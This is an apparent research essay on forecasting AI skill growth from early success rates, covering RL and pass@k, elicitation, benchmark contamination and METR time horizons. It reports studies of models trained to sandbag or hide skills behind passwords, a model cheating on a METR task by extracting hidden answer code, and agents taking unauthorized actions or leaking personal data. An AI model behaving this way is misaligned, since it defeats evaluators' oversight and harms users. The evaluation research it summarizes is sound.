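Cai and colleagues used even less outside help. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve in many attempts, trained the model on a stronger model's solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A model may therefore need only a little instruction to go from no success to an early hint of a skill.

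### New skills, or old ones more often?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or just makes it use existing ones more often. The main skeptical paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

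A model with 128 attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest grade-school problems that the original model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They concluded that the original model could already produce the trained model's solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new solutions.

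One reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and reported new abilities on tasks where the starting model was weak, including puzzles with letter shapes. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, retested ProRL's models with up to thousands of attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once.

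The same retest shows how much a model can improve without gaining a new skill in this sense. On a hard graph-coloring task, the starting model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and the trained model in 96%, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each. On a leg-counting task, the single-attempt rate rose only from 4% to 28%, and with 1,024 attempts per question the starting model solved 40% of the questions while the trained model solved 30%.

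The skeptical view is fairly encouraging for a forecaster who has seen an early hint. A hint means the model already succeeds sometimes, and both sides agree that reinforcement learning can make successes more frequent. They disagree mostly about skills with no hint. However, successes can become more frequent and still occur well under half the time, as the leg-counting result shows.

Newer work gives the optimists more support than the 2025 comparison did. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that pass@256 declines because models train too long on problems they can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is close to 100%, so more practice on that problem can barely raise it but can make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, single-attempt success rose only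 from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also found that some problems unsolved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, which the overall decline had hidden. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. The zero-signal arithmetic doesn't apply here because they score a failure as −1 instead of 0 and don't compare it to a group average, so even a group of failures pushes the model away from what it tried.

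In some cases the gains clearly outweigh the losses. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 33 test problems (11% of the total) that its predecessor had failed to solve in 256 attempts, and failed only one that its predecessor had solved. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model on picture mazes. Before training, the model never solved mazes with two or more turns, even in 512 attempts. Afterward it solved about 10% of those with two.

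*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a sensible way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added abilities only if pretraining had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The skeptics used standard mathematics and programming tests, which cover material that models have already seen extensively. Results on factual recall also fit the skeptics' view. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made correct answers to trivia questions easier to get, but that the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. The training had mostly brought out facts that the model already knew.

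### Putting known steps together

Part of the disagreement is about tasks that combine several simpler skills. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that practice on single steps can create an ability that seemed absent, because errors multiply over the steps of a task. They trained models only on single operations in made-up algebra systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the chains well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse during training.

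In other experiments, doing each step well wasn't enough to solve the whole problem. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement on chained problems unless the model had first seen some worked two-part examples. With those examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts.

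*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) attributes the difference to whether a model, before training, can do each step and whether it ever produces a complete solution. In tests with three small models, some could do every step reliably but still didn't improve, because no complete solution appeared during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this. The models in Wang and colleagues' study avoided the problem because they were trained on single steps, where successes were common.

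An early hint on a long task means the model has produced at least one complete solution, which answers Qu's second question. If the model has succeeded at every separate step but never at the whole task, that is a weaker sign than it looks.

### Why equal hints lead to unequal gains

Gandhi and colleagues gave two models of similar size the same training on Countdown, a number game. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, the player can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both started similarly weak, but after 250 training steps, Qwen succeeded about 60% of the time and Llama about 30%.

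They suspected that the cause was Qwen's habit of checking its work and abandoning approaches that failed. To test this, they first trained Llama on a small set of examples showing those habits, and it then matched Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked equally well, whereas meaningless filler of the same length didn't help. Llama also caught up after extra pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for these habits. This is good evidence that a model's habits determined how much it gained, although it comes from two small models and one game.

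The exact size of an early hint may matter less than expected. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) studied early hints on individual competition problems, meaning problems that two small models solved at least once but in fewer than about 10% of attempts. Over 18 training runs, the starting success rate only weakly predicted which problems would improve most, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.29.

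Independent runs from the same starting model improved on largely the same problems, so the gains weren't random. A perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with them. Between the two starting models, however, gains on the same problems correlated at only 0.25. The best practical predictor of gains in a new run was how much each problem had improved in an earlier run from the same starting model. Outside forecasters often lack the earlier runs that developers have.

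*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) seems to disagree, since it found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterward. But a model's final score includes the score it started with, so this finding doesn't show that the stronger models gained more. Duan also found final success much easier to predict than the gain. When predicting how much a skill below 10% will improve, then, a forecaster shouldn't give much weight to whether the early hint is 2% or 8%.

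### Tasks that a program can check

In the experiment with invented programming puzzles, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles in every training step. The 450 steps before the breakthrough therefore required scoring about 350,000 attempts, which a program can do far more cheaply than human experts could.

The training handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that a scoring program gives the same answer the same score every time. For tasks without such a program, developers train a second model on human preferences to score the answers. The second model only approximates good judgment, so the model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes and get high scores for bad answers. A weak skill may then appear to improve much more than it has.

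Success at writing exploits is easy to check. Carlini and colleagues note that standard tools can distinguish real memory errors from imagined ones, and that all 112 bugs they reported to Firefox from an earlier model's work were real. Mythos Preview's jump on the Firefox test, which Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train for, is a striking example of one skill improving along with others. But the coding skills that Anthropic credits are mostly checkable too, so the jump isn't evidence that gains carry over to work that can't be checked. Anthropic's statement also doesn't rule out security material in the pretraining text.

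There is little evidence that reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check improves performance on tasks it can't. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that reinforcement learning on mathematics left scores on six general benchmarks essentially unchanged, while training on written solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 points. But the paper studied one research model with narrow training, and the leading companies train on a far wider range of tasks. The rising grades on METR's judgment tasks could reflect carry-over from tasks a program can check, but they could just as easily come from larger models or from direct training on human ratings.

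Tasks can also move across this divide. The handbook recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, and giving partial credit for each test passed is one way to do that. If someone finds a cheap and reliable way to check work that now needs expert graders, a skill that has stayed weak for years could start to improve as programming skills have.

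## Could the hint misstate what the model can already do?

All of these estimates start from a measured success rate, which can be too low or too high. A model may score 2% because the testers prompted it badly, when it could already do most of the tasks. Or it may score 2% because its training data contained the answers to 10 of the 500 questions. In the first case, the next model may score far higher even if it is only slightly more capable. In the second, the score is no basis for predicting how well the next model will do.

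### Asking the same model differently

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" before each answer from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Without further training, the model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. When the model had to give the last letters of four names, its score rose from 0.2% to 57.6%. That last gain is about 6.5 units of log-odds, more than the Firefox exploit score gained between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

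The sentence helps because a model that writes out intermediate results can use them in its next step. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had already produced the same effect by putting worked examples in the prompt. Kojima's team lists several GSM8K results for one model, Google's PaLM:

| How the testers asked | PaLM's score on GSM8K |
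|---|---|
| For the answer alone | 12.5% |
| To think step by step | 43.0% |
| With worked examples that show the reasoning | 56.9% |
| With worked examples, taking the most common answer from many attempts | 74.4% |

A forecaster who knew only the first row and then saw a successor score 75% would have credited the successor with an improvement that PaLM could already make.

Some of these gains come only from formatting. In another task, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. It scored 12.8% when asked directly, although guessing would get about half right. When the researchers changed the phrase they used to extract the final answer, the direct score rose to 53.8%, about the level of guessing. Step-by-step reasoning raised the score to about 90% with either phrase, so the gain beyond 53.8% was real. On commonsense questions,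 the added sentence didn't help.

Longer reasoning isn't always the better method either. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that standard prompts hid large models' ability on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and that asking for short answers revealed it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first reported that all 12 of its further-trained models had become 3.0 points worse at commonsense questions. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only a letter, the deficit became a 1.7-point advantage, and they withdrew the claim. But the letter-only format lowered the original model's score on logic questions to below chance.

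### More attempts and better tools

Repeated attempts can also turn a weak score into a strong one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a DeepSeek model up to 250 attempts at each of 300 software bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed more bugs than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the cost.

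Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each, and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which the researchers suspect had seen less code in training, solved none even with 10,000 attempts. A test with one attempt per problem could hardly have distinguished Gemma from Pythia, though only Gemma had any trace of the skill.

These gains depend on being able to recognize which attempts succeeded. Given 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 98.4% of them. When the researchers picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers, they got no more than about 41% right. Some of the correct answers counted in the 98.4% may also have been lucky guesses.

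Better tools can matter as much as extra attempts. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold. With the best public scaffold, the same model scored 62.2%, so whether it solved most of the tasks depended on the scaffold.

### Skills that training has hidden

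Testers who use prompts and scaffolds can't tell how much skill they are still missing, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by deliberately hiding skills. They trained models that were good at a task to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They could measure the full skill with the password, and then tried to recover it without the password.

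They count a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the skill itself. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, light training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden skill. One example can't teach a model to program, so this is strong evidence that the skill was already there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the skill, however many the researchers used. This is a problem for testers when a model may be better than anyone who could write the examples.

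The researchers used reinforcement learning without examples. It usually worked if the model's visible behavior included some successes. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the model imitated a weak model that almost never succeeded. This fits the arithmetic in the previous section, where a group of attempts gives no signal if they all fail.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five versions of a Llama model, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a second team had to identify which ones. The second team classified one of the five correctly when it could only prompt the models and inspect their internal activity, and two when it could also train them. Clever prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct answer from the test in question restored full performance in every model that was hiding a skill,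 while training on examples from other tests didn't.

Some of the honest models also improved after that training, which made the hidden skills harder to identify. This is arguably the most useful result for a forecaster, because it means ordinary models can score lower than they would with a single example.

Neither experiment shows how often this happens in practice. The researchers had put the skills in and then hidden them, which may have made them unusually easy to recover. Gains from heavier training are also hard to interpret. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good examples can pass on behavior that a model would never have produced by itself, so a gain after thousands of examples may be a new skill rather than a hidden one.

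If careful testers can already get 60% from a model that scores 5% with a plain prompt, we can fairly safely forecast that a successor will reach 60% with a plain prompt. The developer mostly has to make the better method the default, as companies did when they trained models to reason before answering. But the rise from 5% to 60% would overstate the pace of progress, so extrapolating from it to predict 95% would be a mistake.

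### Successes without the skill

A faulty checker can produce a hint of a skill the model doesn't have. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in 200, a model with no skill at all has about a 44% chance of appearing to succeed at least twice in 300 attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) notes that for 34 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, the tests don't always give the same result for the same answer.

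Hand-picked examples are worse because they come without a count of the failures. The Russian sentences of 1954 were hand-picked, and so is a screenshot of an AI model's one good answer.

Answers seen in training are harder to detect, and they were part of the reason OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which it had released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description left out.

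Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that hadn't seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced that setting.

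OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini could do this for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5 had the answers during the questioning, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

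The benchmark was therefore wrong in both directions, rejecting good solutions to some tasks and rewarding memory on others. The 31 tasks are only about 6% of the total, so they can't explain the rise in SWE-bench scores described earlier, from 2% to more than 70%. Having seen other tasks may also have helped the models, but OpenAI gives no figure for that. When scores are very low, however, those 31 tasks would be enough to produce an entire early hint.

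Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark as flawed. It also mentions a significant upgrade to Epoch's scaffold in February 2026, so anyone comparing scores from before and after that date should check which scaffold each model used.

### The theory-of-mind claims of 2023

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about someone who has a false belief. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 such tests to language models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none, the first GPT-3 solved about 40%, and a 2022 version solved 70%. The GPT-3 scores are too high to be early hints as defined here, but they raise the same question of whether passing a test shows that a model has the skill.

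In one story, a bag full of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate." Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed small details and recorded the probability that the model gave to "chocolate":

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
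|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it's popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

"Chocolate" is a sensible answer only in the first row. The model was also sensitive to meaningless changes. An accidental extra space in the transparent-bag story changed its answer to a follow-up question, which led Ullman to report that result wrongly at first.

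Ullman argues that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a program gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails at 213 × 261, its average is above 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorized the small ones. This is a good argument against claiming a general skill, though a failure can have other causes. Ullman allowed that models might be missing a simpler inference, and Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

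Kosinski's stricter retest, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), added stories in which the person's belief was true, and reversed versions of every story. A model had to get all eight versions right to pass a task. GPT-3.5 models passed 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 passed 75%. If errors were independent, a model that passed 20% of the tasks would get each version right about 82% of the time, well above guessing. GPT-3.5 probably had some of the skill, but much less than the 2023 results suggested.

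Later models handle altered stories better but still fail some types. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new versions of Ullman's alterations because models might have seen the published ones. GPT-5, Claude and two other reasoning models passed most of them. They nearly always failed two types in which someone moves an object while its owner is away, but the owner can see it immediately on returning. In one failure, Claude identified the story in its reasoning as a classic false-belief task and gave the standard answer. The test was small, with only two stories of each type.

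GPT-4o made frequent errors on another variant, reported in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but GPT-5 was nearly perfect. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) traces part of models' success to a general mechanism for detecting that a belief differs from reality. The skeptics were right about GPT-3.5, but forecasts based on its failures would have been too pessimistic about its successors.

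### What two successes in 300 can show

Even with a perfect checker and tasks the model hasn't seen before, a few successes leave the true rate very uncertain. If a model succeeds twice in 300 attempts, the observed rate is 0.67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 2.4%. The interval excludes true rates that would produce two or more successes, or two or fewer, less than 2.5% of the time.

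If there are no successes in $n$ attempts, the highest true rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 attempts, that is about 1%. A model with no successes may be just as good as one with two. If a model's true success rate is 0.5%, it will have no successes in 300 attempts about 22% of the time and exactly two about 25% of the time.

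Suppose again that each generation adds one unit of log-odds. A model at the bottom of the 0.1% to 2.4% range would need about seven generations to reach 50%, and a model at the top about four. Small improvements are also hard to detect. If the next model succeeds 6 times in 300 instead of 2, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between two equally good models more than a quarter of the time. The jump in Firefox exploits from 2 to 181 in 250 attempts is far too large to be chance.

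More attempts narrow the range, to between 0.4% and 1.0% for 20 successes in 3,000. But the calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts were ten tries at each of 30 tasks, and both successes came from the same task, the evaluator has seen the model solve only one task in 30. The share of similar tasks that the model can sometimes solve could then range from about 0.1% to 17%.

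### Checks on a hint

Four checks catch most of these errors, and a developer with access to the model can usually run all of them.

- Write fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty, and keep them private. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of no success in 300 fresh attempts is only about 0.2%, so a zero would be strong evidence that the original score came from memory or a faulty checker.
- Reword the tasks, first without changing the correct answer and then, as Ullman did, with a small change that should alter it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports both the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording and the share it gets right in all of them. Models often fail the original wording but succeed on another. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, add that more scale or reasoning can let a model succeed on more questions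 while making each success less repeatable.
- Run every task several times, keep the results for each task separate, and read the successful attempts. Then run the best ones again, because picking the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates ability, a bias that *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for.
- Test at two levels of elicitation, once with a plain prompt and simple tools and once with the best prompt, scaffold and light training available. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for the two levels on SWE-bench Verified, 54% and 87% for the start of 2026. A large gap between the levels suggests that the next model can improve quickly by making the better method routine. If the score stays near 2% at both levels, majority success probably depends on a real gain in ability.

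## How far is success in most attempts from reliability?

A model that has just begun to succeed in most attempts still fails nearly half the time. How far it is from reliability depends largely on how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer and messier. The best-known evidence on this comes from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

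### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the curve is

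$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta\log_2\frac{h}{t},$$

where $\beta$ is the log-odds a model loses each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%. Both horizons measure difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people do.

The original tasks gave a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. With the larger task set it adopted in January 2026, METR found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In November 2026, the reported doubling time was about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

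The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis while allowing for errors in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

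METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January tasks, because the best models now solve most of those tasks. Small choices in the analysis then affect the results more. METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Cheating can also make reliability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating, so it is weak evidence of how often the model does the work honestly.

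### The gap between 50% and 80%

These are the figures METR first published for three models. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes the ones for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |

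In about six months, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold, while the 80% horizon grew two and a half times. Someone who needs a model to succeed 80% of the time therefore saw much less progress than they would expect from the headline 50% figure.

The widening could partly be noise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a revised figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR says the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar over the longer run.

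The 80% horizons of late 2025 may also have seemed to stall because difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The late-2025 horizons were all around half an hour, where this easy stretch ends, but Fithian's result doesn't establish that this is why they seemed to stall.

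### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon $T$ as its half-life:

$$P(t)=2^{-t/T},\qquad t_q=T\log_2\frac{1}{q}.$$

Here $t_q$ is the length of the longest task at which the model succeeds with probability $q$. The next table shows what a 50% horizon of ten hours would imply under Ord's model and METR's S-curve. The S-curve is shown with two slopes, METR's usual 0.6 and the 0.37 that reproduces the gap for Opus 4.6.

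| Success rate | Ord's model | S-curve, slope 0.6 | S-curve, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 2 hours | 43 min |
| 95% | 44 min | 20 min | 2 min |
| 99% | 9 min | 3 min | 6 seconds |

Even in Ord's model, the most optimistic of the three, a ten-hour horizon shrinks to less than one hour at the 95% success rate required for reliable mastery. Each further nine of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

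The data differ from Ord's model in two ways. First, the model implies that the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but METR's ratios above range from 5.5 to 14. Second, it implies that every task as long as the 50% horizon has an even chance of success. If so, six runs of such a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. But on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

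Both departures make sense if tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. An agent then fails some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, which lowers the 80% horizon.

This also limits how much repeated attempts can help. Seven independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, produce at least one success 99% of the time. But GPT-5 could not have reached 99% on METR's two-hour tasks this way, because it never solved about a third of them.

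The bottom row of the table is the least trustworthy. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. The six-second figure is hard to believe, because in March 2025 METR was already reporting nearly 100% success on tasks under four minutes. The S-curve fits the middle of the data but isn't a reliable guide at the far end.

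### Failures that an average hides

A model can also be unreliable in ways that no success rate records. Rabanser and colleagues (2026) borrowed four measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which the essay *AI's Reliability Gap* (2026) summarizes:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes with small changes in those conditions.
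- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how much harm its failures do.

The tests used GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require tools such as web search, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Reliability was well below accuracy, and newer models were no better than older ones on some of its component measures. Minor changes to names or data formats could make agents fail, and agents misjudged which kinds of task they would succeed at. GPT-5.5 committed violations of medium or high severity, such as taking unauthorized actions or exposing personal data, on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12%.

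Two benchmarks are weak evidence that reliability generally lags behind accuracy. Consistency is also hard to track over time. A model with a 10% chance of success gets the same result on two attempts 82% of the time, because it usually fails both. With a 50% chance of success, the results match 50% of the time, and with a 90% chance they match 82% of the time again. Unless researchers correct for this, a model that progresses from an early hint of a skill to success in most attempts will seem to become less consistent.

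Benchmarks that report pass^k (the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed) are more useful. The essay lists two with very different patterns. On TaxBench, a set of tax tasks built from real client questions, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded in about 78% of single attempts, but succeeded five times out of five on only about 29% of tasks. That is almost exactly $0.78^5$, the result expected if every task had the same 78% chance of success. On the banking version of τ-bench, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 37% of single attempts and four times out of four on about 21% of tasks. If every task had the same 37% chance, it would have succeeded four times out of four on only about 2% of tasks.

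The banking agent's average was low, but it did roughly a fifth of its tasks dependably, and a bank that could identify those tasks in advance could hand them over to it. The tax model's average was twice as high, but the scores don't show any group of tasks that a firm could trust it to do without checking.

Some of the largest drops come when the task becomes more like ordinary work. Human-in-Loop-Bench removed information that the agent needed and tested whether it would ask for it. Models solved 75% to 89% of tasks at least once in three tries with complete information, but only 4% to 24% when information was missing. On LOCA-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 96% to 14.7% as the material it had to work through grew from about 8,000 tokens to 256,000. On SusVibes, Claude Fable 5 with the Cursor scaffold scored 72.6% on whether its code worked and 29% on whether it was secure.

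Newer models have probably raised these scores. The drops are still informative because each compares like with like, and they suggest that a model can succeed in most attempts at the tidy version of a job while showing little more than an early hint of the skill on the untidy version.

### What another nine costs

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on AI for self-driving cars, argues that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as getting a demonstration to work 90% of the time, and so does going from 99% to 99.9%.

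This is close to what the S-curve implies. The steps from 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, and 99% to 99.9% each require a gain of 2.2 to 2.4 in log-odds, so they should take about the same time if ability grows steadily.

The time it takes to add a nine of reliability depends on the field. In a comparison of domains, METR found that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, based on how long the car goes between failures, was doubling about every 20 months. Cutting failures to a tenth takes 3.3 doublings, so at that rate a nine would take about five and a half years. On METR's software tasks, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, a nine would take about one year under Ord's model. Karpathy's rule is about work rather than time, so if AI does more of the work, the later nines could arrive faster than the earlier ones.

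But the rule holds only if the same kind of effort keeps working. If the last failures have a different cause from the first, such as an ambiguous instruction, better training on the task won't remove them.

### The same agents inside companies

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), measured how unevenly agents perform on such work. It found that in October agents working without human help completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary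 by Task* (2026).

The two reports are compatible because "can carry out" doesn't specify a success rate. Researchers who took the September announcement to mean they could hand over a day's work and get it back finished would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmark extrapolations are badly misleading, using these data and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He converted models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR horizons and compared them with the companies' internal 80% horizons. For matching models, the converted figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on September 1, his 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes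 for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

OpenAI's success rates roughly support the twelve-minute figure, though it seems very short for agents that finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The last two rows of the table below come from drawing METR's S-curve through the two rates for each month.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
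| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

This also fits Naam's claim that the internal 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend. The implied 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. But the calculation is fragile because it extends a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

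Progress looks much better when measured directly by the success rates. They rose by about 1.0 and 1.3 log-odds units in seven months, or roughly 2 a year. METR's doubling time implies about the same pace for its own tasks. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they delegated harder work as the agents improved, the true gain was larger.

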